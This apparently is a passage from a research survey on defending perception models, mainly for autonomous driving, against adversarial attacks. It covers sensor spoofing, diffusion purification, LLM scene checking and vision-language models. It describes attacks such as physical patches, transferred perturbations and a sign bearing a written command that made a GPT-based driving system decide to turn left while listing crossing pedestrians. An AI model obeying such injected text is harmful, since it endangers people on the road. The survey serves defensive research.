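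The attacker's control over the measurements seems to matter more. Spoofing a lidar changes the record of where light came from, not how light travels, and with enough false points the record is consistent with the physical law. PercepGuard became much weaker once the attacker could falsify the car's speed, even though it was still true that people walk slowly.

A second sensor that the attacker hasn't tampered with can help, but it isn't always enough. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* found that simple lidar spoofing succeeded less than 5% of the time against many systems that combine lidar with a camera, even without a special defence. But the paper's main attack defeated such systems by spoofing only the lidar. The attacker places false points in line with a real object, as seen from the camera, but at a different distance. The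 camera image still shows an object in that direction, so the data from the two sensors seem consistent.

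## Pulling inputs back towards natural images with outside data

The defences described so far leave the input unchanged and check the predictions made from it. Another approach replaces the input with a similar but ordinary picture before classification. This approach uses general knowledge of what photographs look like, rather than rules about signs or pedestrians. A system can get that knowledge from a huge image collection or from a model that generates images.

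### The natural-image hypothesis

Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs. Researchers call this fraction the manifold of natural images and picture it as a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) hypothesise in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* that adversarial perturbations push an image off this surface, producing one that no physical process could have created. Moving the image back to the nearest point on the surface should then remove the perturbation and keep the content. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) compare adversarial images with optical illusions in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, since illusions also exploit inputs unlike those people normally see.

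Some evidence supports pulling inputs back towards natural images as a defence. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran each image through a generative model before classifying it. A standard attack designed without accounting for this step reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy on small photographs from about 95% to zero. After processing, the classifier labelled 89.6% of the attacked images correctly, about the same as for processed clean images.

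But the hypothesis doesn't cover physical attacks. A photograph of a stop sign with stickers is already a natural image. The nearest natural image is the photograph itself, so even a perfect version of this defence would leave the stickers in place. Moving a picture by one pixel also produces a natural image.

Classifiers also make mistakes on natural images. Dubey and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier that mislabels about 24% of clean test pictures, so an attacker might get a wrong answer using a natural image. The defence also needs a way to measure which natural images are nearest to an input. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, so the defence has to compare images with a neural network, which an attacker can try to fool.

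### Searching billions of photographs

Dubey and colleagues replaced each input with similar pictures from a database:

1. A ResNet-50 network converts the input into features, a list of 256 numbers taken from one of its layers.
2. A search finds the 50 database pictures with the closest features.
3. The system looks up the main model's label probabilities for those pictures, which it computed in advance.
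4. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities and outputs the most probable label.

The input affects the answer only through the search. The largest database held about 50 billion public pictures from a social media site, for which the researchers used more compressed features. A smaller one held a billion pictures with hashtags that matched ImageNet's classes. Because the main model supplies the label probabilities, the database adds information about what pictures exist but nothing new about what they show.

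Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any of the 1,000 classes, and the main model is usually unsure about them. The best weighting scheme therefore gives more influence to confident predictions. If s₁ is a neighbour's highest label probability and s₂ to s₂₁ are the next 20, its weight is

w = (s₁ − s₂)³ + (s₁ − s₃)³ + … + (s₁ − s₂₁)³.

A neighbour with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two labels has a weight of about 14.4. A neighbour with 0.2 for its top label and 0.04 for each of 20 others has a weight of about 0.08, so the first counts roughly 175 times as much.

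The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet. The l_2 norm of the perturbation was 6% of the image's norm, or about 8 steps out of 256 per colour value in an image of medium brightness. In what Dubey and colleagues call the grey-box attack, the attacker had access to the main model. In their black-box attack, the attacker computed the perturbation on a smaller network and transferred it to the main model. Neither attacker took the defence into account.

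| Defence | Clean | Attack on main model | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Search, 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| Search, 100 million Flickr pictures | 61.3 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
| Search, 1 billion pictures chosen by hashtag | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| Search, 50 billion pictures chosen at random | 67.6 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| Vote over crops of the input | 65.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
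| Image quilting | 41.4 | 37.9 | 61.8 |

Searching the billion outside pictures instead of the ImageNet training set raised accuracy under the first attack by 17.6 points. Much of this gain came from better recognition in general, since accuracy on clean images rose by 21 points. The attack reduced accuracy by 39% from its clean level with the smaller database and by 32% with the larger one. With voting over crops, which needs no database, accuracy fell by 30%, to within a point of the billion-picture search. Image quilting, which rebuilds the input from small patches of other pictures, was the most accurate method against the transfer attack but the least accurate on clean images.

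Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the database doubled, so each further gain of that amount requires twice as many new pictures as the one before. At the same database size, choosing pictures by hashtag added 1 to 4 points of accuracy. The database of 50 billion pictures did worse than the hashtag database despite being 50 times larger, probably because its pictures were selected at random and its features were more compressed.

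The choice of layer involved a trade-off. Early layers of a network respond to edges and textures, and later ones to whole objects. Features from late layers gave higher accuracy overall because they match pictures by content. Features from early layers also match pictures by irrelevant details, but they lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew, since a small change in pixels has not yet built up much in those layers. The researchers chose a late layer, which made the search more accurate but more vulnerable to perturbations.

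### Attacks on the search

Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks that assume the attacker knows about the defence. One adds the main model's loss on the neighbours to the usual objective. The other ignores the classifier's output and pushes the input's features away from those of its 50 nearest neighbours, so that the search returns other pictures. When the attacker had the main model, the feature network and the billion-picture database, the defence provided only limited robustness.

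Keeping the database secret helped. In tests where the attacker and defender each had 500 million pictures, the defence remained effective when the two collections overlapped little, but accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew. The researchers concede that this is security by obfuscation, but argue that few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of pictures.

An attacker who has the feature network might not need the database. They could alter a picture of a dog until its features match those of a cat photograph, and the search should then return cats from any large database. Neither of the two published attacks worked this way, so the robustness measured with a secret database may depend partly on the attacks chosen.

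These accuracy figures can also overstate the harm, because many of the remaining errors were between similar classes, such as a golden retriever and a labrador. Someone who wants a forbidden picture to pass as harmless has to change the label much more than that, and the search may make this harder even when it fails to recover the exact class.

### Adding noise and removing it

A generative model can replace the database. The method of Nie and colleagues, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. Starting from pure noise, such a model can generate a new picture. DiffPure starts from the input instead. It adds a moderate amount of noise, runs the denoising steps, and passes the result to the classifier. This is called diffusion purification. If x is the input and z is random noise, the noisy picture is

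√α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. For small photographs, DiffPure's main setting corresponds to an α of about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 40 steps out of 256, while the perturbation changes each value by at most 8.

This comparison makes the noise look more powerful than it is. A small photograph has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8 steps gives a perturbation with an l_2 norm of about 443 steps. Random noise spreads over all directions in the space of images, and typically amounts to only about 40 steps in the direction of the perturbation, or about a tenth of the perturbation's size. Nie and colleagues prove that noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that this amount of noise is enough. The denoising steps must remove most of the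 remaining perturbation.

Adding more noise hides more of the adversarial perturbation but also more of the image. In tests of DiffPure in *ADBM* (2024), raising the number of noise steps from 100 to 150 increased accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it provides a certificate of robustness. DiffPure does not, so the evidence for its robustness comes from the attacks that researchers have tried.

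In the first results, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, it kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l_∞ limit of 8 steps, compared with 65.2% for the best classifier of the same design adversarially trained without outside data. On ImageNet at a limit of 4 steps, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier kept 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training.

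### Why the figures fell

To attack DiffPure as a whole, an attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics processor usually has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This method needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

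In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) approximated the purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps to compute gradients directly. They used projected gradient descent and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs, because the purifier adds different noise every time. This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the same attack used adjoint gradients.

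Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the approximation. Their attack saves the picture after each denoising step and recalculates the rest as needed. This roughly doubles the computing time but gives the exact gradient. The table shows how the estimates of DiffPure's accuracy changed, in percent, at the same l_∞ limits as before.

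| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.6 | 40.9 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.8 | 38.7 |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 42.2–49.0 | – |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | 41.8 | 22.0 |

Du and colleagues measured 34% with a larger ImageNet classifier. They used only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each ImageNet figure has a sampling error of 4 to 5 points. The CIFAR-10 figure is more certain because it comes from 510 pictures.

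Even an attack aimed at the whole system can make a defence look more robust than it is. Du and colleagues also attacked DiffPure using the gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used to break earlier defences. DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than twice its accuracy when the attack used exact gradients.

Randomness can also make a defense look weaker than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported that its attack cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and combined the answers from 50 purifications of each picture, accuracy was 61.6%. An evaluation that stops at the first wrong answer can count an attack as successful even if the system usually labels the picture correctly.

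Another purifier, GDMP, shows that a defence can improve against attackers who don't know about it while becoming weaker against those who do. It guides the denoising to keep the result similar to the input. Lee and Kim found that one form of this guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but cut accuracy under their attack from 38.4% to 6.9%. Keeping the result close to the input preserves the image's content, but it apparently also preserves the perturbation.

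### Purification in 2025 and 2026

Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger purifier, which cleans the image eight times and uses less noise in the early rounds. Its accuracy under their attack was 55.8% on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with exact gradients.

Researchers still test new purifiers in different ways. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's evaluation, including its approximate gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients and warns that AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion defences, but it still uses AutoAttack to compare itself with adversarial training. That comparison may favour the purifier. In Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.8% under projected gradient descent, while a leading adversarially trained classifier kept 63.4% and 66.0%. Because each defence scores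 higher under a different attack, a fair comparison uses the lower figure for each.

The computation required is another obstacle. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks, so a car approaching a sign could not use it. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies image compression as another way to move inputs back towards natural images, also lists heavy computation as a major drawback of diffusion defences.

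Transformations that take less computation also work less well when attackers know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that view web pages as images. On 60 pages from online shops, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

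### How much of this knowledge came from outside

DiffPure's main experiments added little or no outside knowledge in the form of new pictures. Its diffusion model for CIFAR-10 learned from CIFAR-10, and its model for ImageNet learned from ImageNet. Each diffusion model therefore trained on the same data as the classifier, but learned to restore pictures rather than label them.

Du and colleagues ran one of the few tests that vary the purifier's training data. They defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with three versions of a simpler diffusion model. Under attack, the classifier was 35.5% accurate with the version trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% accurate with the version trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with pictures from ImageNet. That gain is too small to distinguish from chance with 510 test pictures. With the version trained on photographs of food, accuracy was only 7.7% under attack,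 although it was still 82.8% on clean pictures.

A purifier therefore seems to need pictures like those it will protect, though adding more such pictures made little difference in this test. The result also counts against a simple reading of the natural-image hypothesis. Photographs of food are natural images too, but a model trained only on them evidently doesn't learn which details belong in a picture of an aeroplane.

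### Outside images in adversarial training

Outside data can also help before deployment. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues improved adversarial training with about 500,000 unlabelled photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label the photographs, and then adversarially trained a new classifier on both sets. Some of the added labels are wrong, but the extra pictures still help because a classifier needs many more examples to resist perturbations than to recognise clean pictures.

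Training on outside pictures can make a classifier more robust. Nie and colleagues quote 2022 figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, for CIFAR-10 at an l_∞ limit of 8. A large classifier trained by Sven Gowal and colleagues had 57.2% accuracy under attack without outside pictures and 65.9% with them.

Generated pictures then matched this result without any new photographs. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues trained a classifier of the same design on pictures from generative models that had learned only from CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under attack was 66.1%. The two classifiers used different training methods, so the pictures may not explain the whole result. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from having more examples, whether or not they contain new information about the world.

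The best 2022 RobustBench results that Nie and colleagues quote are robust accuracies of 66.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on ImageNet at a limit of 4. Larger networks and more generated images have since raised these records, to about 74% on CIFAR-10 by 2024. DiffPure's 41.8% on CIFAR-10 under exact gradients is far below even the 2022 record. Its 22% and 34% on ImageNet are also below the 2022 record for adversarial training, although the 34% is within sampling error of it.

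### One more component to attack

Search and purification both run on every input. If f is the classifier and T is the search or the purifier, the system computes f(T(x)) instead of f(x) for an input x. An attacker who knows T can look for a small change to x that makes T output a picture of something else. The attack succeeds even if that output is a natural image, as when T turns a perturbed picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog.

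Lee and Kim found that adding a purifier can make an adversarially trained classifier less robust. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 69.0% alone, 58.2% with a purifier using 100 noise steps, and 53.0% with 200. Nie and colleagues had found that combining the two defences improved robustness, but they computed their attacks with adjoint gradients. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for small changes to its own input, and the purifier may turn a small change into a larger one that was not covered in training.

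If the outside data is used only as extra training pictures, the deployed system is a single network, with no database or generator for an attacker to compute gradients through. Knowing the pictures could still help an attacker build a substitute model for a transfer attack. Attackers could also try to plant harmful pictures in the training set, as they could in a search database.

Purification still has two practical advantages. An operator can put a purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining it, and the purifier doesn't depend on one type of perturbation. In Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a classifier adversarially trained on l_∞ perturbations kept 19.2% accuracy under an l_2 attack with a limit of 1 and 4.8% under an attack that shifts parts of the picture slightly. DiffPure kept 70.9% and 55.0% accuracy under the same two attacks. DiffPure's figures rely on adjoint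 gradients and are probably too high, but Du and colleagues measured 77.7% with exact gradients at an l_2 limit of 0.5. A purifier may therefore still help against attacks the classifier wasn't trained on, though nobody seems to have repeated the shifting attack with exact gradients.

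## Pretrained vision and language models as a source of commonsense

Most of the defences described so far need someone to write the knowledge down first. The road sign system covered only 12 of 43 sign types because writing rules takes so much work. A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, and in doing so picks up many such facts without anyone listing them. For example, it can usually recognise that a stop sign doesn't travel along a motorway. A vision-language model adds a vision encoder, a network that converts a picture into numbers the language model can process together with text.

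Researchers also still use written rules. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses explicit reasoning to correct misread traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, and reports accuracy gains of 5% to 56%. The misreadings came from conditions such as rain, not from an attacker, and the evaluation covered only situations where the rules applied. A pretrained model might also handle situations that no rule covers.

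Researchers use pretrained models in three ways. A language model can evaluate a text description of the scene, a vision-language model can replace the classifier, or a pretrained model can help train a smaller classifier that then runs without it.

### Judging a description of the scene

HUDSON, which Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024) present in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, checks the output of a car's perception software without receiving any images:

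1. Extra code in the driving software collects the label, position and speed of each tracked object, along with the car's own movement, the lanes, the weather and the type of street.
2. A template turns these data into sentences covering several successive frames.
3. A language model reads the sentences, with instructions to look for inconsistencies.
4. The model chooses an action, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and explains its choice.

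The instructions describe three kinds of inconsistency. A stop sign that becomes a speed limit sign from one frame to the next is temporally inconsistent. A pedestrian moving at 70 km/h is spatially inconsistent, and a 100 km/h sign in a school zone is contextually inconsistent. The motion checks described earlier needed a separately trained model or a formula, but here one language model checks for all three.

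Song and colleagues first attacked four earlier driving agents based on language models, causing a crash or a traffic violation in 63.26% of cases. Some agents looked up similar past situations, all of them free of attacks, and copied the actions that had worked in them. GPT-Driver reported that a stop sign had changed into a 100 km/h sign but still didn't brake.

The researchers then tested HUDSON in CARLA with 33 attack setups, each with four clean frames followed by three attacked ones. In 3,300 cases run with GPT-4, HUDSON detected 83.3% of the attacks and made a safe decision in 86.4%. Two small open models did worse. Llama 3 detected 63.6% and made safe decisions in 73.9%, while Gemma 1.1 detected 73.6% and made safe decisions in 80%. The table gives GPT-4's results in percent.

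| Attack | Detected | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Change an object's label | 100 | 100 |
| Remove an object | 100 | 100 |
| Add a vehicle | 96.7 | 100 |
| Add a pedestrian | 71.7 | 76.7 |
| Add a stop sign | 90.0 | 13.3 |
| Move a vehicle into the car's path | 97.2 | 100 |
| Move a pedestrian into the car's path | 25.2 | 72.5 |
| Move a vehicle out of the car's path | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| Move a pedestrian out of the car's path | 58.8 | 92.5 |

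In the last four rows, the detection rates average 57.3%, as reported, but the rates of safe decisions average 77.5%, not the reported 88%. If the table is right, HUDSON made safe decisions in about 83% of all cases.

The stop sign row shows that detecting an attack is easier than correcting its effect. GPT-4 usually found the sudden sign suspicious but stopped anyway, and the researchers counted these unnecessary stops as failures. Stopping is defensible when the sign might be real, but it also lets an attacker halt the car whenever they like.

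### How much the language model contributes

HUDSON's instructions tell the model to be careful when labels change rapidly or objects suddenly go missing, and the tested attacks produce exactly these signs. When Song and colleagues removed the driving instructions, GPT-4 flagged none of 330 attacked scenes and made a safe decision in only 14.5% of them. The model evidently had enough knowledge to identify the scenes as implausible, but it accepted the description unless instructed to question it. People therefore still supply part of the knowledge, as English instructions instead of logical rules.

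Achieving the perfect scores also requires less commonsense than it might seem. A few lines of ordinary code could detect when an object vanishes or changes its label between two frames, but the researchers didn't compare HUDSON with such a program. The language model's advantage should be greatest when the problem is harder to specify, as when a car's label changes to "stop sign" and the model infers that a stop sign can't be moving.

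On 100 clean scenes, GPT-4 always made a safe decision but wrongly flagged seven of them. Five were empty roads, which it classified as unrealistic. In the other two, a simulator bug had changed a vehicle's identification number. Real tracking software also loses objects and renumbers them, so the false alarm rate could be higher on actual roads.

Slow responses were another obstacle. GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to respond, during which a car travelling at 43 km/h covers about 140 metres. Gemma took 2.4 seconds, during which the same car covers about 29 metres.

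### What HUDSON assumes about the attacker

Song and colleagues assume that the attack begins only after the system has recorded some clean frames, and that the attacker can't tamper with the connections between HUDSON and the driving software. GPT-4 did better with more clean frames. But stickers on a stop sign can fool the classifier from the first frame, so HUDSON may have no clean frames. It would then have to rely on context alone, and "Speed Limit 45" can be plausible on many roads.

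An attacker who knows about the checks could also avoid sudden changes, for instance by slowly moving a vehicle's detected position into the next lane. The published tests don't include an attacker who adapts this way.

The researchers also assume that the attacker can change values in the description, such as an object's speed, but can't add free text. This is why they chose a model that receives no images. *CHAI* (2025) shows that text added to a scene can change a driving system's decision. A system that used GPT to interpret camera images initially decided to brake for pedestrians. When a sign with a written command was added to the scene, the system decided to turn left, even though it still listed the pedestrians who were crossing. Commands in Spanish and Chinese also worked. If HUDSON's descriptions ever included the words on signs, an attacker could write part of the model's input.

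No published study appears to have repeated the HUDSON experiment with newer models, although GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1 are now several generations old. The closest recent work, *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), addresses a different attack. It uses camera images and movement sensors to check whether the car's satellite position is false. It draws on more evidence than HUDSON but doesn't test whether a newer model would judge HUDSON's descriptions better.

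### Replacing the classifier

In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models for perception itself and tested six of them on three tasks: naming German road signs, choosing whether to steer left, steer right or go straight, and finding cars.

The models' general knowledge wasn't enough to identify the traffic signs reliably. Without further training, they named between 1% and 31% correctly, although the open question "Identify this traffic sign" may have made their answers hard to match to the official names. Fine-tuning the models, or training them further on examples of the task, raised their accuracy on clean signs to between 88% and 99%.

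The researchers then applied three physical attacks, though they tested them on images. One casts a shadow on a sign, another puts a dirt-like patch on the road, and the third covers a car in a camouflage pattern. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for vision-language models that were each fine-tuned for a single task.

| Task | Ordinary networks | Vision-language models, range | Vision-language models, average |
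|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 39.1 and 73.1 | 8.6–15.8 | 12.7 |
| Steering | 40.4 | 0.3–14.3 | 7.8 |
| Finding cars | 33–35 | 0.1–7.1 | 5.4 |

The paper's summary gives an average loss of under 8% for the vision-language models, but these figures average 8.7 points. The gap between the two kinds of model is still large. Adversarial training closed only part of it, raising one ordinary network's accuracy on shadowed signs from 23% to 60% but cutting its accuracy on clean signs from 96% to 68%.

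These results don't show how well the vision-language models would withstand an attack designed for them. MohajerAnsari and colleagues call the attacks black-box but don't say which models they computed them on. In earlier work, other researchers had used the shadows against a small sign classifier, the road patch against the driving software OpenPilot, and the camouflage against the detector YOLOv3. If the camouflage images were computed on YOLOv3, the comparison favours the vision-language models, because the ordinary car detector was YOLOv5, a later design in the same family.

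Computing time has become less of a problem. On a data centre processor, one of the older models took 851 milliseconds per answer, while the newest, NVILA, took 80, which is within the 100 milliseconds the researchers consider acceptable. Fitting such a processor into a car is a separate problem.

A vision-language model can also look for signs of tampering instead of replacing the classifier. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model the input together with similar examples from a database of known attacks. With Google's Gemini 2.0, this system classified images as attacked or clean with 98% accuracy. Because the database supplies knowledge about previous attacks, the result is weaker evidence about general commonsense. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) needs only clean examples. It uses CLIP, a model trained to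 match pictures with captions, and flags images whose similarity to a set of text prompts is unusual. Because CLIP is a neural network that anyone can download, an attacker can include it when searching for a perturbation.

### Teaching a smaller classifier

LAMDA, which MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) describe in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, uses pretrained models only during training. NVILA first describes each type of sign, for example as white with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder related to CLIP then converts the descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. These lists stay fixed while an ordinary image classifier trains to minimise

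L = L_label + λL_description + μL_name.

The first term is the usual loss on the correct label. The second trains the network to give each picture features that match the description of its sign and no other. Suppose a picture's features have a similarity of 0.8 to the right description and 0.6 to the only alternative. LAMDA divides both by a constant, such as 0.1, giving scores of 8 and 6 and a probability of 0.88 for the right description. Training then pushes this probability towards 1. The third term uses the similarity between names, so that confusing "speed limit 50" with "speed limit 60" is penalized less than confusing it with "no entry".

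After training, the system keeps only the classifier, which runs as fast as before. The next table shows the percent accuracy of four common image networks on attacked German signs, without and with LAMDA. The sticker attack uses the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

| Network | Shadow | Bright light | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 50.4 → 54.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 55.3 → 60.4 |
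| Swin-T | 71.1 → 74.4 | 75.6 → 76.6 | 66.9 → 69.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.1 → 76.3 | 71.1 → 75.4 | 58.9 → 60.8 |

On a set of American signs, LAMDA also improved accuracy under every attack, by up to 13.2 points. None of the nine other defences tested helped in every case, but adversarial training was not tested.

A small physical test of LAMDA used a real "Speed Limit 35" sign with two printed bars stuck on it, photographed from four distances. Each of the four networks classified each photograph, and 12 of the 16 answers were correct with LAMDA, compared with six without it. The greatest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers in about 0.3 seconds.

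One control experiment suggests that the content of the sign descriptions matters. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant texts, ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed signs was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, whereas with the real descriptions it was 12.5 points higher. But irrelevant texts may train the network to treat the wrong signs as similar, so they are a poor substitute for texts that carry no information.

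Some of the figures need checking. The reported gains imply 99.99% accuracy on clean German signs for all four networks, including two that started at about 96%. Several results for the competing defences also look doubtful. For five of them, the change in accuracy on shadowed signs with Swin-T matches, to two decimal places, the change the same group published for a different network in 2025. The two networks' accuracies without a defence were 71% and 23%, so identical changes are unlikely.

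As in the earlier study, the attacks were transfer attacks. The researchers computed the adversarial images on two fixed sign classifiers and then reused them on the tested networks. They leave adaptive attacks that use the trained network's own gradients to future work.

### Attacks made for vision-language models

Vision-language models look much weaker when the attack targets them directly. *MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety tests, computed perturbations on three such models. On object recognition, the perturbations succeeded in 99.6% of cases against LLaVA, 86.4% against InstructBLIP and 50.4% against Qwen-VL. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' sign test, versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL lost only 11 to 16 points of accuracy. The contrast is large, but the two tests used different tasks and alterations, so it can't isolate the effect of targeting.

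Such an attack needn't involve the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes gradients only through the vision encoder, which takes much less computation than computing them through the whole system. The language model receives the encoder's output instead of the image, so it can't use what it has learned about roads to check the image itself.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attacks transfer between driving models. In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and the attacker controls an advertisement on a nearby bus shelter. The researchers optimised a patch for the advertisement so that the model would recommend driving on. They sent about 6,000 queries to the model and adjusted the patch according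 to its answers, without using gradients.

The table gives the percentage of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

| Patch computed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Patches made for another model succeeded in 58% to 72% of frames. On a simulated motorway, where the patch was meant to make the car turn towards a barrier, they succeeded in 62% to 74%. Fernandez and colleagues emphasise a "transfer rate" of 73% to 91%, but this is the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original one. They also miscalculated one ratio. The LeapVAD patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself, so the ratio should be about 1.01, not 0.85.

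The results have two other weaknesses. Each percentage comes from five simulated drives with 8 to 12 frames each, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers also recorded how often the models recommended the unsafe action with no patch present, but their tables omit this figure, so readers can't tell how many of the errors the patch caused. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) includes such a baseline for a different threat. LMDrive, a driving system that uses a language model, failed in 77.5% of runs with misleading road features, such as rails, and in 11.25% of runs without them.

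Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the models' vulnerability to their vision encoders. Developers often build on the same few pretrained encoders, so the broad training that supplies the knowledge may also give many systems the same weakness. The attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time against the three models' combined answers.

Defences for these driving models are scarce. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that researchers haven't evaluated most of the broader defences on driving. *GuardAD* (2026) is an exception that returns to written logic, checking a pretrained driving model's decisions against safety rules and stepping in when they break one. Under three published attacks, it reduced accident rates by 23% on average, but they remained higher than without an attack.

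### Knowledge or mismatch

The pretrained models in the two studies by MohajerAnsari and colleagues may have been robust because they had learned enough about signs and cars to recognize them despite a shadow or a strange paint job. Another plausible explanation is that the attacks were made for other models.

There is good reason to expect a mismatch between earlier physical attacks and vision-language models. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that these attacks usually optimise a detector's or classifier's final scores, such as the confidence that an object is a car. A vision-language model produces a sentence instead, so a pattern tuned to another system's scores need not affect it. The high success rates of attacks computed on vision-language models also suggest a mismatch.

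But mismatch can't easily explain everything. The ordinary networks in the sign test probably weren't the attack's original target either, and one of them, ViT-small, still lost 73 points. ViT-small is a transformer, a quite different design from the small convolutional classifier that other researchers had developed the shadow attack for. Vision-language models must therefore have some advantage against transferred shadows, which could come from language, from having seen millions of shadows during training, or merely from their size.

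An experiment could separate these explanations by generating the same type of attack against each model and testing every attack on every model. All attacks would need the same limits, such as shadow area and number of queries. The invented figures below show possible results for accuracy under attack.

| Model tested | Attack computed on small network | Attack computed on vision-language model |
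|---|---|---|
| Small network | 25% | 80% |
| Vision-language model, if mismatch explains its robustness | 85% | 25% |
| Vision-language model, if it is robust in itself | 85% | 70% |

Published results fill only parts of this table. MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared both kinds of model under attacks apparently made for ordinary networks. *MMDT* and Fernandez and colleagues attacked vision-language models directly, but on other tasks and without an ordinary network for comparison.

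Even a result of 70% wouldn't prove that commonsense was responsible. The experiment would also need a version that uses the same vision encoder, fine-tuned on the same pictures, but replaces the language model with a plain classification layer. If that version did equally well, language would have contributed nothing beyond its role in training the encoder. The types of error would also be informative, because a model that uses its knowledge of shapes should rarely mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, even if an attacker can still make it read 50 as 80.

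For LAMDA, the test would be much easier to run, because the finished system is an ordinary classifier. Researchers could run a standard gradient attack on networks trained with the real descriptions, with the same descriptions shuffled among the signs, and with none. Shuffling would keep the texts as varied but make them wrong for their signs. If the real descriptions still gave the highest accuracy under attack, the knowledge in them would be helping against an attacker who has full access to the classifier.

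## Outside knowledge in defences for language models

To alter a text, an attacker has to swap words, add words or rewrite whole sentences, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A reader can see every change, so the attack works if the meaning stays the same for the reader but the model's answer changes. Turning "the drug is safe" into "the drug is unsafe" adds two letters and reverses the claim, while a complete rewording can preserve it. No l_p norm captures that difference, so text has no counterpart to the limit of 8 steps out of 256 on pixel changes.

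### Word relations in inference models

Early work on knowledge in text models concerned natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Max Glockner and colleagues built a test set by changing one word or phrase in each sentence. In such a test set, "a woman plays a guitar" implies "a woman plays an instrument" and contradicts "a woman plays a violin". Many models that did well on ordinary sentences lost more than 20 points of accuracy on this set.

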